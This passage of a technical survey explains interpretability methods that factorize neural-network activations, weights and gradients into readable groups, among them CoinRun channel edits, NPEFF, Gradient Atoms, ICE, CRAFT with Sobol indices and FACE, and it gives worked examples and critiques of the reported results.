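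| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mostly caused the failures expected from its label. Removing the left-moving enemy group also increased failures caused by right-moving enemies from 12 levels to 97, probably because enemies can turn round.

Invisible buzzsaws caused failures on 32.20% of levels (last row). Removing the group raised the failure rate only 39% of the way to that figure, and repeating the procedure raised it about 50% of the way before other abilities suffered. The group is therefore part of the network's buzzsaw detection but far from all of it. Because the groups were nearly single channels, the experiment is better evidence for the choice of channels than for combining them.

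### Diverse training and readable groups

The same factorization gave much less interpretable groups on networks trained on fewer levels. CoinRun generates its levels at random, and Hilton and colleagues trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged what share of each network's eight groups was interpretable. The table shows the average across networks and researchers, with the lowest and highest judgments in brackets.

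| Training levels | New levels completed | Groups judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

"Understanding RL Vision" proposes the "diversity hypothesis" that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. A network that sees only 100 game levels can memorize them instead of developing a general coin detector. The results by layer also fit the hypothesis. CoinRun randomizes where objects are but draws them from a small set of images, and the interpretable groups were in the layer that locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorized colour patterns, and later ones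 mixed objects in ways that nobody could interpret.

The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. The judges could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge counted 53% of the groups as interpretable and the other counted 9%. The criteria also asked whether the attribution made sense, and a group that focused on background objects lost marks. Yet the networks trained on few levels seem to have used the background to track how far through a level they were, so a group that accurately showed this poor strategy would have lost marks. The design of the network also mattered, because using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 gathered the object detectors into one layer, where they were easier to find.

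Still, these flaws can't easily explain a trend this large. When groups are unreadable, the analyst may have chosen the wrong $k$ or the wrong target, or the network may not have learned anything a person would recognize.

### Factorizing the weights between layers

Unlike activations, gradients and attributions, the trained weights do not depend on which inputs the analyst supplies. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) factorized the weights of GoogLeNet to find out how its neurons are built from earlier ones.

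A neuron with a 5 × 5 filter has one weight for each combination of relative position and input channel. Flattening the positions gives a table with 25 rows and one column per input channel. Since weights can be positive or negative, the researchers used one-sided NMF, which requires only one factor to be non-negative. Here that factor is $W$, so each group is still a non-negative combination of channels, while the entries of $U$ may have either sign. The group excites the neuron from positions where its entry in $U$ is positive and inhibits it from positions where the entry is negative. The roles of the two matrices are the reverse of those in semi-NMF.

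GoogLeNet's high-low frequency detectors look for fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other. Reduced to two positions and three input channels, with two channels for fine texture and one for smoothness, such a detector might have these weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&-1\\ -2&-1&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-1\\ -1&1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Fine texture on the left excites the detector and fine texture on the right inhibits it, while smoothness does the opposite. A mirror-image detector uses the same two groups with the signs in $U$ swapped. Voss and colleagues found this pattern in GoogLeNet, where two groups explained much of how six detectors connect to an earlier layer. The top five channels in the high-frequency group have weights between 0.93 and 0.55, so the group combines several channels, whereas the groups in CoinRun are each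 close to a single channel.

Activations don't show what suppresses a neuron, because after a ReLU, a neuron that receives strong inhibition and one that receives no input both output zero. They can show that two channels fire on the same photographs, but not whether one feeds the other. Weights can also reveal patterns that hold for a whole layer. In networks that average over all positions before classifying, the weights of the last layers form horizontal bands. *Weight Banding* (2021) reports that no individual weight is unusual, and that the uniformity was so striking that its discoverers thought it must be a bug.

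Weights have the opposite limitation to activations, because they don't reflect how often a channel fires. A large weight on a channel that almost never fires adds as much to the squared error as an equally large weight on one that fires constantly. The size of a weight is also as arbitrary as the size of an activation, since the rescaling that changed the grass channel's activation by a factor of 100 would change its outgoing weights by the inverse factor.

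When the neurons of interest are several layers apart, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of successive layers together and ignore the nonlinear functions between them. This lets them skip narrow "bottleneck" layers, whose neurons are often polysemantic, but it gives misleading results for boundary detectors, which respond to an edge between fine and smooth texture in either direction. Such a neuron takes input from a detector like the one above and from its mirror image. The weights of these two detectors add up to zero everywhere, which wrongly suggests that fine texture has no influence. In the actual network, the ReLUs pass on the output of whichever detector is active, so the neuron responds to both.

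The researchers list three general drawbacks of studying weight groups. First, a group may itself be polysemantic, as in a boundary detector where one group mixes both directions of edge. Second, the groups no longer line up with the nonlinear functions, which act on one channel at a time. If two channels in a group receive 3 and −3, the ReLU outputs 3 and 0, which we couldn't work out from the group's total of zero. Third, if each neuron has its own groups, assembling an overall picture is hard without translating everything back into neurons.

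### Which weights an example depends on

NPEFF (non-negative per-example Fisher factorization) combines weights and inputs. *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) starts from the idea that if a model processes two texts in the same way, its predictions on both should be sensitive to the same weights.

For one text $x$, they take each possible answer $y$ and compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to every weight in the model. (The gradients earlier in this section were with respect to activations.) Multiplying each gradient by itself and averaging over the answers, in proportion to their probabilities, gives the per-example Fisher matrix:

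$$F(x) = \sum_y p(y|x)\; \nabla \log p(y|x)\; \nabla \log p(y|x)^\top$$

Its use is to predict what happens if we nudge the weights by a small amount $\delta$. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions on $x$ is approximately $\tfrac12 \delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$. In a model with only two weights, suppose one text has

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 4&0\\ 0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Changing the first weight by 0.1 gives a divergence of about ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02, and a small change to the second weight has no effect, so the model's output on this text depends only on the first weight.

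NPEFF then describes each text's matrix as a non-negative mixture of $k$ shared patterns:

$$\min_{U\ge 0,\,h} \; \sum_i \Big\| F(x_i) - \sum_{g=1}^k U_{ig}\, h_g h_g^\top \Big\|_F^2$$

Each $h_g$ is a direction in the space of all the model's weights, and $U_{ig}$ measures how much text $i$ depends on it. As in NMF, a text may depend on several directions at once. The update for $U$ is close to Lee and Seung's multiplicative rule. The method groups texts and weights, so an analyst who wants groups of neurons would have to work out which neurons those weights belong to.

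The matrices are far too large to store. For a model with 360 million weights, each text's matrix would have about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ entries. Matena and Raffel avoid writing them out, and they compress each gradient with a random projection, which mixes its hundreds of millions of values into about 8,000 or 16,000 numbers while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. They also rescale every matrix to the same magnitude, because a few atypical texts with very large matrices would otherwise dominate the error, as the grass channel did.

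The current version of the NPEFF paper applies the method to the language model SmolLM2 on four tasks. For one pattern in a question-answering task, the top examples are all questions about the year someone died. Human judges saw a common theme in the top examples for 78% of the patterns on topic classification and 90% on question answering, compared with 3% and 1% for random sets of examples.

The themes don't prove that the model relies on the patterns, so Matena and Raffel ran a perturbation test. For each pattern, they recovered a direction in the model's weights from a compressed version of that direction, assuming that only a few weights matter, and removed most of its overlap with the other patterns. They shifted the weights both ways along this direction and kept the more selective result. They then divided the average KL divergence on the pattern's 16 top examples by the average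 on random examples. A ratio of 1 would mean that the shift disturbed both groups equally on average.

| Task | NPEFF | NPEFF, top answer only | Gradient clustering | SVD of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2 classes) | 16.5 | 16.9 | 3.79 | 5.55 |
| Topic (10 classes) | 22.0 | 25.5 | 14.2 | 4.48 |
| Intent (151 classes) | 12.5 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 2.34 |
| Question answering | 45.1 | 51.1 | 33.0 | 3.95 |

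The top examples were not simply easier to disturb, since their Fisher matrices were slightly smaller than average. But the test is less independent than it looks, because the Fisher matrix by construction predicts how the output changes when the weights do. A pattern that fits a text's matrix well should therefore disturb that text. The high ratios confirm that this prediction still holds after compression and recovery, and for a shift in the weights that is not tiny. They don't show that the answers changed in the way the theme suggests, for example that the model lost only its ability to give years of death.

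The lower-compute variant in the table uses only the gradient of the model's most likely answer. It is more selective on every task but overlooks influences on the other answers. Matena and Raffel counted patterns whose 16 top examples all had the same correct label but not the same prediction, which suggests an influence that was relevant but sometimes outweighed. On the 151-class task, 20.5% of NPEFF patterns fit this description, compared with 1.8% for the lower-compute variant, 6.3% for SAE features and none for k-means clustering of gradients, which allows only one group per text.

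Outvoted influences may explain part of why examples in a prompt help. On the sentiment task, the model was right 63.8% of the time without examples and 91.6% with six. The researchers labeled each pattern "positive" or "negative" using the true labels of its top examples, then added up the coefficients each text had when the prompt contained no examples. This vote was right 88.7% of the time and agreed with the six-example model on 89% of texts. Although sorting the patterns required true labels, much of the information the model needed was evidently present without examples in the prompt.

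### From gradients to pieces of the network

To study what a model learns from its training documents, Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, factorizes the gradients themselves without building a Fisher matrix for each example. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instructions and responses, computed one gradient per document and described each gradient as a sparse combination of 500 shared directions. Before factorizing, Rosser rescaled the gradients with an approximate Fisher matrix for the whole training set, so that a step of a given length changes the loss about equally in every direction. Otherwise the directions to which the loss is most sensitive would dominate the factorization.

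The readable directions correspond to kinds of task, such as arithmetic, grammar correction and yes/no questions, rather than to subjects such as history. Most directions were not readable. Rosser scored each by the average cosine similarity between the gradients of its top documents, and only 43 of the 500 scored above 0.1. A direction with a low score could still have a strong effect. Shifting the model's weights along a direction for bulleted lists, which scored 0.103, raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94%, and the opposite shift lowered it to zero. The yes/no direction scored 0.647 but raised the corresponding behaviour by only 12 percentage points. Suppression was usually easier than amplification, but we should discount this result somewhat, because an incoherent model also stops writing lists. Rosser saw the model lose coherence at large shifts along the yes/no direction.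 Testing random shifts of the same size would show how much of the suppression comes from such damage.

Related methods split the weights themselves into pieces. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the basic requirements: the pieces must add up to the original network, each must be simple, and only a few should be active on any one input. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), each piece of a weight matrix has rank one, so it reads one weighted group of inputs and writes to one weighted group of outputs. A learned function estimates which pieces the model needs for each input. Unlike plain weight factorization, this method does not give a separate piece to a large weight that never affects the output. A variant called local loss landscape decomposition instead reconstructs a gradient for each example, which makes it similar to NPEFF.

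*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this approach to a language model. It reports that the pieces of attention layers have specific, interpretable roles and typically span several attention heads, the parallel units built into each layer. It also describes editing the model's weights by hand to change one of its computations, much as Hilton and colleagues did with a single channel in CoinRun.

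## Using groups to explain a classifier's decision

A classifier computes one score per class, so explaining its decision with neuron groups means working out how much each group adds to a score. Olah and colleagues estimated this with gradients, which can mislead when a group's effect depends on what else is in the image. The estimate is exact at the last layer of many image classifiers, and several methods build on this.

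### Concept activation vectors

These methods present their groups as concept activation vectors (CAVs). A CAV is a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for something a person can name. The idea comes from TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" score, a user collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell the activations of the two sets apart. The direction it learns is the CAV for stripes. TCAV then checks whether a small step in that direction raises the "zebra" score.

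The user has to think of a concept, such as stripes, before testing it. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, point out that the range of possible concepts may be unbounded and that users may choose badly. ACE (automated concept-based explanations), published in 2019, does not require the user to choose concepts. It cuts the images of one class into segments, clusters the segments by their activations and uses the centre of each cluster as a concept activation vector (CAV). But each segment can belong to only one cluster, ACE discards the outlying segments, and it is hard to reconstruct the activations from the clusters to see what the clusters leave out.

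Each row of $W$ is a direction in activation space, so a neuron group can serve as a concept activation vector (CAV). Finding the group requires no labelled examples, and multiplying $U$ by $W$ approximately reconstructs the activations.

### Splitting the score at the last layer

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, used this property to build a method called ICE. They stack the last convolutional layer's activations for images of one class into a table, with one row per position, and factorize it. "Invertible" refers to mapping the coefficients back to activations.

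Many classifiers, including ResNet50, end in two simple steps after that layer. Global average pooling averages each channel over all $P$ positions of the image, and a linear layer multiplies the averages by trained weights and adds a constant. If $q$ is the column of weights for one class and $b$ is the constant, the class score is

$$y = \bar a\,q + b, \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} A_p$$

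where $A_p$ is the row of activations at position $p$. Now write $A = UW + E$, where $E$ is whatever the groups fail to reproduce. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so $\bar a = \bar u W + \bar e$, and

$$y = \sum_{g=1}^{k} \bar u_g\,(W_g\,q) \;+\; \bar e\,q \;+\; b$$

The score is now the sum of one contribution per group, a residual and a constant. Each group's contribution is its average coefficient in this image, $\bar u_g$, times a weight, $W_g q$, that is the same for every image.

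In the earlier four-position example, the "dog" score changed by 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0 per unit of ear, snout, wheel and window. If these are the last layer's weights, the animal group's weight is still 1.2 and the car group's is still −0.1. The groups' average coefficients over the four positions are 1 and 0.5, so they contribute 1.2 and −0.05 to the score. The residual is zero because the groups reproduce the table exactly. They reproduce an image consisting of the single position (3, 1, 0, 1) only roughly. For that image, the weighted sum of the real activations is 1.7. The groups contribute 1.68 and −0.03, and the residual is the remaining 0.05.

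The split works because averaging and the final layer are both linear. At an earlier layer, ReLUs lie between the groups and the score, so a group's effect depends on what else is active. For such layers, Zhang and colleagues use the average gradient over many images as the group's weight, which may be wrong for any one image. Even at the last layer, the split applies only to scores. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is nonlinear, so we can't divide a probability of 90% among the groups in the same way.

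Mutahar and Miller kept ICE's groups but replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree, which predicts using a series of if-then rules about the groups. They argue that numerical weights are hard to interpret and that a tree also shows how groups combine. In their study with human participants, the tree was easier to interpret than ICE's linear explanation.

### Fidelity by substitution

Since $UW$ has the same shape as $A$, we can give it to the rest of the network in place of the real activations and see whether the output changes. Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity this way on two ResNet50 networks, one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one for CUB's 200 classes of bird photographs. They computed separate groups for each class and varied the number of groups from 5 to 50 in steps of 5.

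The first measure of fidelity is the share of images that keep their predicted label, with only the top five classes as candidates. The second is the relative change in the score of the correct class, which also captures changes too small to affect the label. PCA had the best fidelity on both measures, NMF was close, and k-means was worst, the same order as for reconstruction error. All three improved with more groups, but the gap between PCA and NMF widened.

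With 30 or more groups, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5% for PCA and NMF. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting this loss and using the simplified model where accurate explanations matter most. Its explanation would then be exact, because nothing would remain outside the groups.

### Which groups people recognized

Fidelity doesn't measure whether people can understand the groups, so Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 157 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks. They assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, one for each combination of three methods and three network-dataset pairs.

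For each image, the researchers computed ten groups for its class and kept the five with the highest weights. Participants saw the image with the region for one of these groups highlighted. They also saw five rows of example images, one per group, and picked the row that matched the highlighted region. Then they described each group in one or two words. Participants practiced on five images before being tested on 15. Guessing would give 20% correct, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that. The table shows the average share of correct choices.

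| Network and dataset | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF had the highest average in all three comparisons. Its lead over PCA was significant each time (p < 0.001), but its lead over k-means was significant only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that NMF groups are at least as interpretable as k-means clusters. With about 17 people per condition, a moderate difference between the two could easily have failed to reach significance.

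The methods differed less clearly in participants' one-or-two-word descriptions. The researchers measured how similar these descriptions were in meaning and found a significant difference only on CUB, where NMF and k-means both scored 0.70 and PCA scored 0.59.

Participants often didn't notice when they had misunderstood a group. On ImageNet with ResNet50, those who saw PCA groups chose correctly 37.8% of the time but reported 78.3% confidence, making them about as confident as those who saw NMF groups. Asking users whether an explanation makes sense to them is therefore a poor way to test it.

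The display may have put PCA at a disadvantage. It showed only images with high coefficients, but PCA coefficients can also be strongly negative, and a direction such as "more animal and less car than average" is hard to understand from images at only one end. The task also tests only whether a group's examples look recognizably alike, so people could do well even with groups that have no influence on the classifier.

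### CRAFT: crops and recursion

In CRAFT (concept recursive activation factorization), each row of the table represents an image crop, whereas in ICE each row represents one position. Fel and colleagues cut each image into crops, enlarge the crops to full size, run them through the network and average each channel over all positions. A user can then interpret a group by looking at the crops with the highest coefficients. ACE fills in the area around each segment with a uniform value, which can create artifacts. Crops avoid this problem and resemble the training inputs of modern classifiers, which often include random crops.

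Fel and colleagues also argue that ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image as a different concept from grass at the top. But all positions share the same columns in ICE's table, so this would happen only if the network's activations for grass differed between the top and the bottom.

CRAFT selects images by the network's prediction, not by the true label, so misclassified images are included. In its best-known example, ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential groups for this decision were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow. The network had apparently responded to the astronaut's trousers as if they were ski pants.

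Some groups remain vague. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the last layers of a classifier, which make the activations of all images in a class more similar so that the final layer can separate the classes. Different parts of a parachute picture may end up with similar activations, and NMF can't separate them at those layers. For a vague group, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and factorizes these into subgroups. An analyst can repeat this until the subgroups are clear.

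To test whether recursion helps, Fel and colleagues recruited 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. Participants first saw five crops of the same class and had to pick the one that came from a different group.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, original groups | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Odd one out, subgroups | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the subgroup | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Chance is 20% in the first two rows, so both kinds of group were fairly coherent. The improvement from recursion was significant for non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for experts (p = 0.18).

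For the last row, the researchers showed participants a crop that belonged to both a group and one of its subgroups and asked which set of images it matched better. About three quarters chose the subgroup. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any narrower set of similar images would probably look like a better match, whether or not the earlier layer represents the distinction.

### Measuring importance with Sobol indices

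A group can be easy to recognize and still have no effect on the prediction, so CRAFT ranks groups by importance. Fel and colleagues measure importance with total Sobol indices instead of gradients, because gradients are noisy, especially far from the output. Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output.

The method multiplies each group's coefficient by a random number $M_g$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output $Y$. Repeating this many times shows how much the output varies. The total Sobol index of group $g$ is the share of this variance that would remain, on average, if we fixed the random numbers of all the other groups:

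$$S_g = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\text{others}})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Suppose there are two groups and the score is $Y = 3M_1 - M_2$. A random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of $Y$ is 9/12 + 1/12 = 10/12. With $M_2$ fixed, 9/12 remains, so the first index is 0.9. The second index is 0.1, and it would be the same if the second group raised the score instead of lowering it, because the variance depends on the square of each coefficient.

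Now suppose either group alone is enough for the class, so that $Y = \min(M_1 + M_2, 1)$. With both groups fully present, the sum is 2, and the output stays at 1 if either changes slightly. The gradient is therefore zero for both groups, and a gradient-based ranking would rate both as unimportant. The variance of $Y$ is 1/18. If we fix one group's random number, an average variance of 1/30 remains, so both total indices are (1/30)/(1/18) = 0.6. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two groups, so it is counted twice.

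Sobol indices add little at the last layer if $Y$ is the raw class score. The score is then a sum of contributions, as in ICE, and each index is the square of one contribution divided by the sum of all the squares. Squaring removes the sign and exaggerates large contributions. The indices are more useful at earlier layers, where groups interact. Computing them still requires varying the groups independently, so the network also processes combinations that may never occur in photographs, such as a strong dog's ear group with almost no fur.

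Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on more than 100,000 images using deletion and insertion. In the deletion test, they removed the most important groups from the reconstruction and measured how fast the class score fell. In the insertion test, they added the most important groups first and measured how fast the score rose. The score fell faster under deletion and rose faster under insertion when they ranked groups by Sobol index than by TCAV's gradient-based score. This also held for groups from PCA and ICA.

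One likely reason is that the gradient alone does not reflect how strongly a group is present. A group with a large weight and a tiny coefficient would rank high, although deleting it changes almost nothing. The test also resembles the Sobol calculation, which scales down the same coefficients and records the effect on the same output. The test confirms that the indices predict the effect of removing groups, but it does not independently check whether the groups are right.

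### Heat maps for a group

In ICE, the coefficients at each position already form a heat map. CRAFT averages over positions before factorizing, so it needs another way to show where a group is in an image. Fel and colleagues ask which pixels the group's coefficient depends on. Ordinary backpropagation can trace this dependence from the activations back to the pixels. The step from activations to coefficients is harder, because non-negative least squares finds the coefficients by a search rather than a formula we can differentiate.

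Implicit differentiation solves this by taking the conditions that hold at the end of the search and computing how the coefficients must change for those conditions to still hold when the activations change slightly. For non-negative least squares, a coefficient that is zero normally stays at zero, while the positive ones follow the ordinary least-squares formula. For example, the animal group's coefficient is (2 × ear + 1 × snout) / 5, so it rises by 0.4 per unit of ear and 0.2 per unit of snout.

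Leaving out the sign constraint would give the wrong rates of change when groups overlap. In the earlier example with the "floppy ear" group (2, 1, 1) and the "fur" group (0, 0, 3), activations of (4, 2, 1) gave a fur coefficient of zero. Under unconstrained least squares, one more unit of activation in the fur channel would raise the fur coefficient by 1/3 and leave the ear coefficient unchanged. With the constraint, a small increase in that channel leaves the fur coefficient at zero and raises the ear coefficient by 1/6 per unit. Given the correct rates, any standard method for drawing heat maps from gradients, such as Grad-CAM, can draw one for each group.

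### Whether the explanations helped

Fel and colleagues evaluated CRAFT on a benchmark that tests whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. Participants study images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation of each prediction, then predict the classifier's output on new images. The utility score is their average accuracy over three sessions, divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

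The benchmark has three scenarios. In one, the classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves but has a bias that participants could discover. In another, it classifies leaves using features that non-experts rarely know. In the last, it distinguishes kit foxes from red foxes and makes mistakes that are hard to explain.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
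| Best ordinary heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, groups only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, groups and heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT raised participants' accuracy from about 62% to 94% on huskies and wolves. On leaves it raised accuracy from about 75% to 86%, only slightly more than the best heat map did. On foxes, participants who had seen CRAFT's explanations were right about 52% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had seen no explanations, and none of the other methods beat that baseline either.

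In *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel reports that ordinary heat maps could find biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. He suggests this may be because they show where a model responds but not what it responds to, and he presents CRAFT as a way to show both. The fox results indicate that there was also another obstacle. Naming an ear or a patch of fur may not help much if both species have them and the classifier relies on a subtle difference in shape or on a combination of features.

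### FACE: penalizing changed predictions

In the earlier dog photograph, a unit of grass activation added 0.01 to the "Labrador retriever" score and a unit of snout activation added 1, but plain NMF assigns the same squared error to losing either one. Suppose "Labrador retriever" leads the only other plausible class by 0.5, and neither channel affects that class's score. Removing the unit of grass leaves the probability of "Labrador retriever" at 62%, while removing the unit of snout lowers it to 38%, so the classifier picks the other class.

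Bhusal and colleagues found such failures in practice. They selected images that the classifier ResNet-34 labelled correctly and replaced its activations with reconstructions. For the class "train" in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, only 40% of the images kept the correct label when the reconstructions used CRAFT's groups. Even when the label stayed the same, the classifier's probabilities could change a lot.

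Their method, FACE (faithful automatic concept extraction), adds a penalty for this:

$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\; \tfrac12\|A-UW\|_F^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \hat p\big)$$

Here $p$ contains the class probabilities that the network computes from the real activations, $\hat p$ contains those it computes from the reconstruction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the dog example, the KL divergence is about 0.12 without the snout and 0.00001 without the grass, so the penalty is much smaller for leaving out the grass.

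Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on ten ImageNet classes, five COCO classes and four attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They used 25 groups throughout. The table shows their results on ResNet-34. For the insertion and deletion scores, they tracked the classifier's accuracy as they added or removed the most important groups. Higher is better for both scores.

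| Data | Method | Squared error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
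| | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

FACE had the lowest divergence and the best insertion and deletion scores on all three datasets, and again on a second network, MobileNetV2. It also kept 100% of the correct labels for the classes the researchers plotted on ResNet-34.

It is much less clear that the penalty caused the improvement. When Bhusal and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 at every value they tried from $10^{-25}$, which is practically no penalty, to $10^{-5}$. The divergence was higher at every larger value, including 0.420 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1.744 at $\lambda = 10^5$. The penalty therefore never reduced the divergence in this test, even though divergence is what it penalizes. The researchers suggest that a strong penalty is hard to optimize when a network has a thousand classes.

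The starting values made a large difference. For the ImageNet class "golf", starting from NNDSVD instead of random numbers lowered the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. The CelebA results also suggest that something besides the penalty affected performance, because FACE had a lower squared error than CRAFT even though CRAFT minimizes only squared error. Adding a penalty can't bring squared error below its minimum, so either CRAFT's search stopped at a poor solution or the two procedures differed in some other way.

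Some evidence suggests that the KL term does have an effect. Replacing it with either of two other penalties raised the divergence on ImageNet from 0.220 to 0.279 or 0.315, but the divergence should have stayed about the same if the term had no effect. On CelebA, insertion and deletion scores improved until $\lambda$ reached about $10^5$, perhaps because four classes are easier to match than a thousand. A comparison with $\lambda = 0$, using the same starting values and search procedure, would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty.

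Bhusal and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute changes in all the class probabilities add up to at most

$$\sum_c |p_c - \hat p_c| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)}$$

FACE's divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet gives a limit of 0.66 on average, out of a possible maximum of 2. That still allows a third of the probability to move from one class to others. The inequality holds for any reconstruction, so CRAFT's divergence of 0.240 gives a limit of 0.69. The guarantee therefore depends on the size of the divergence, and a penalty in the objective does not ensure that the divergence will be low on new images.

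The penalty also does not determine which groups are right, because it depends only on the product $UW$ and is therefore equal for any two sets of groups that give the same reconstruction. FACE ranks a rabbit's fur above its head, and facial features above the hair in portraits labelled "gray hair". Bhusal and colleagues take these rankings as showing what the classifier really relies on, but preserved predictions alone cannot establish that, as a later section discusses. They did not test whether people find FACE's groups easier or harder to understand than CRAFT's.

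### Text classifiers

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapts CRAFT to text classifiers, such as one that decides whether a film review is positive. The rows of the table are excerpts from texts that the classifier assigns to one class, and the columns are the activations of its last layer before the classification step. An excerpt can be a whole text, a sentence or a clause. Jourdan and colleagues rule out single words because their meaning is usually too vague to explain anything. In their experiments, they use whole texts or sentences of at least six words, because shorter sentences in their beer reviews were too simple to convey the ideas they were looking for.

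NMF finds the groups and Sobol indices rank them, as in CRAFT. To show which words a group responds to, the method removes one word or clause at a time and recomputes the group's coefficient. If the coefficient is 1.5 for "The acting was superb" and 0.4 without "acting", that word gets a score of 1.1. The researchers avoid tracing gradients back through the attention layers because they consider this unreliable for explanations.

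Jourdan and colleagues report that the groups matched the aspects of a review that people had marked, even though the method never used those marks, and that deletion tests confirmed the groups' influence. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes the method as model-agnostic, but the method requires non-negative activations. Transformers often produce activations of both signs at the last layer, so a user may have to insert a ReLU there and retrain the classifier. The explanation then applies to a slightly different model.

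### Explaining uncertainty

Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, use the same steps to explain why a classifier is unsure rather than why it chose a class. They run each input several times with random neurons switched off and measure uncertainty by how spread out the predictions are. Then they divide the inputs into certain and uncertain ones, compute NMF groups for each set, and use Sobol indices to find which groups most affect whether an input counts as uncertain.

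For example, one classifier labelled a white wolf "Samoyed", a breed of white dog. The groups that explained the label showed a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those that explained the uncertainty showed a wolf's head, fur and legs.

Roberts and colleagues then used the groups to decide which inputs the classifier should reject. In each of 20 runs, they gave ResNet50 1,000 images, 40% of them from outside its training distribution. They ranked the images for rejection by combining the uncertainty with whether each image's strongest group came from the certain or the uncertain set. This gave higher accuracy on the remaining images than rejecting by uncertainty alone (p < 10⁻⁶), mainly because it removed more of the out-of-distribution images.

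In another test, the groups helped to separate images spoiled by blur or noise from unfamiliar but usable ones. Ranking images by the coefficients of the noise-related groups scored 88.4 on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect, while ranking them by total uncertainty scored 79.9. The comparison somewhat favours the groups, because the researchers chose the noise-related ones with a model they had trained to recognize noise, in place of a person inspecting the groups. Sobol indices scored 86.1, slightly worse than the plain coefficients. Roberts and colleagues suspect that weakening a group changes little when an input is already very uncertain, so the variance the index measures is small.

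They also trained the language model BERT to predict people's occupations from short biographies, after adding a ReLU to its last layer. The most important group for uncertain "physician" predictions responded to female pronouns, but also to phrases such as "sleep medicine specialist". Its coefficients had a correlation of 0.3 with gender. Removing the group corrected the predictions for many professors and chiropractors whom the model had misclassified as physicians. It also improved a measure of fairness between men and women by 0.0027, about 40% of the 0.0069 improvement that would have come from correcting every false "physician" prediction. The correlation with gender is modest and the group clearly contains more than gender, so the gain may come partly from its other content.

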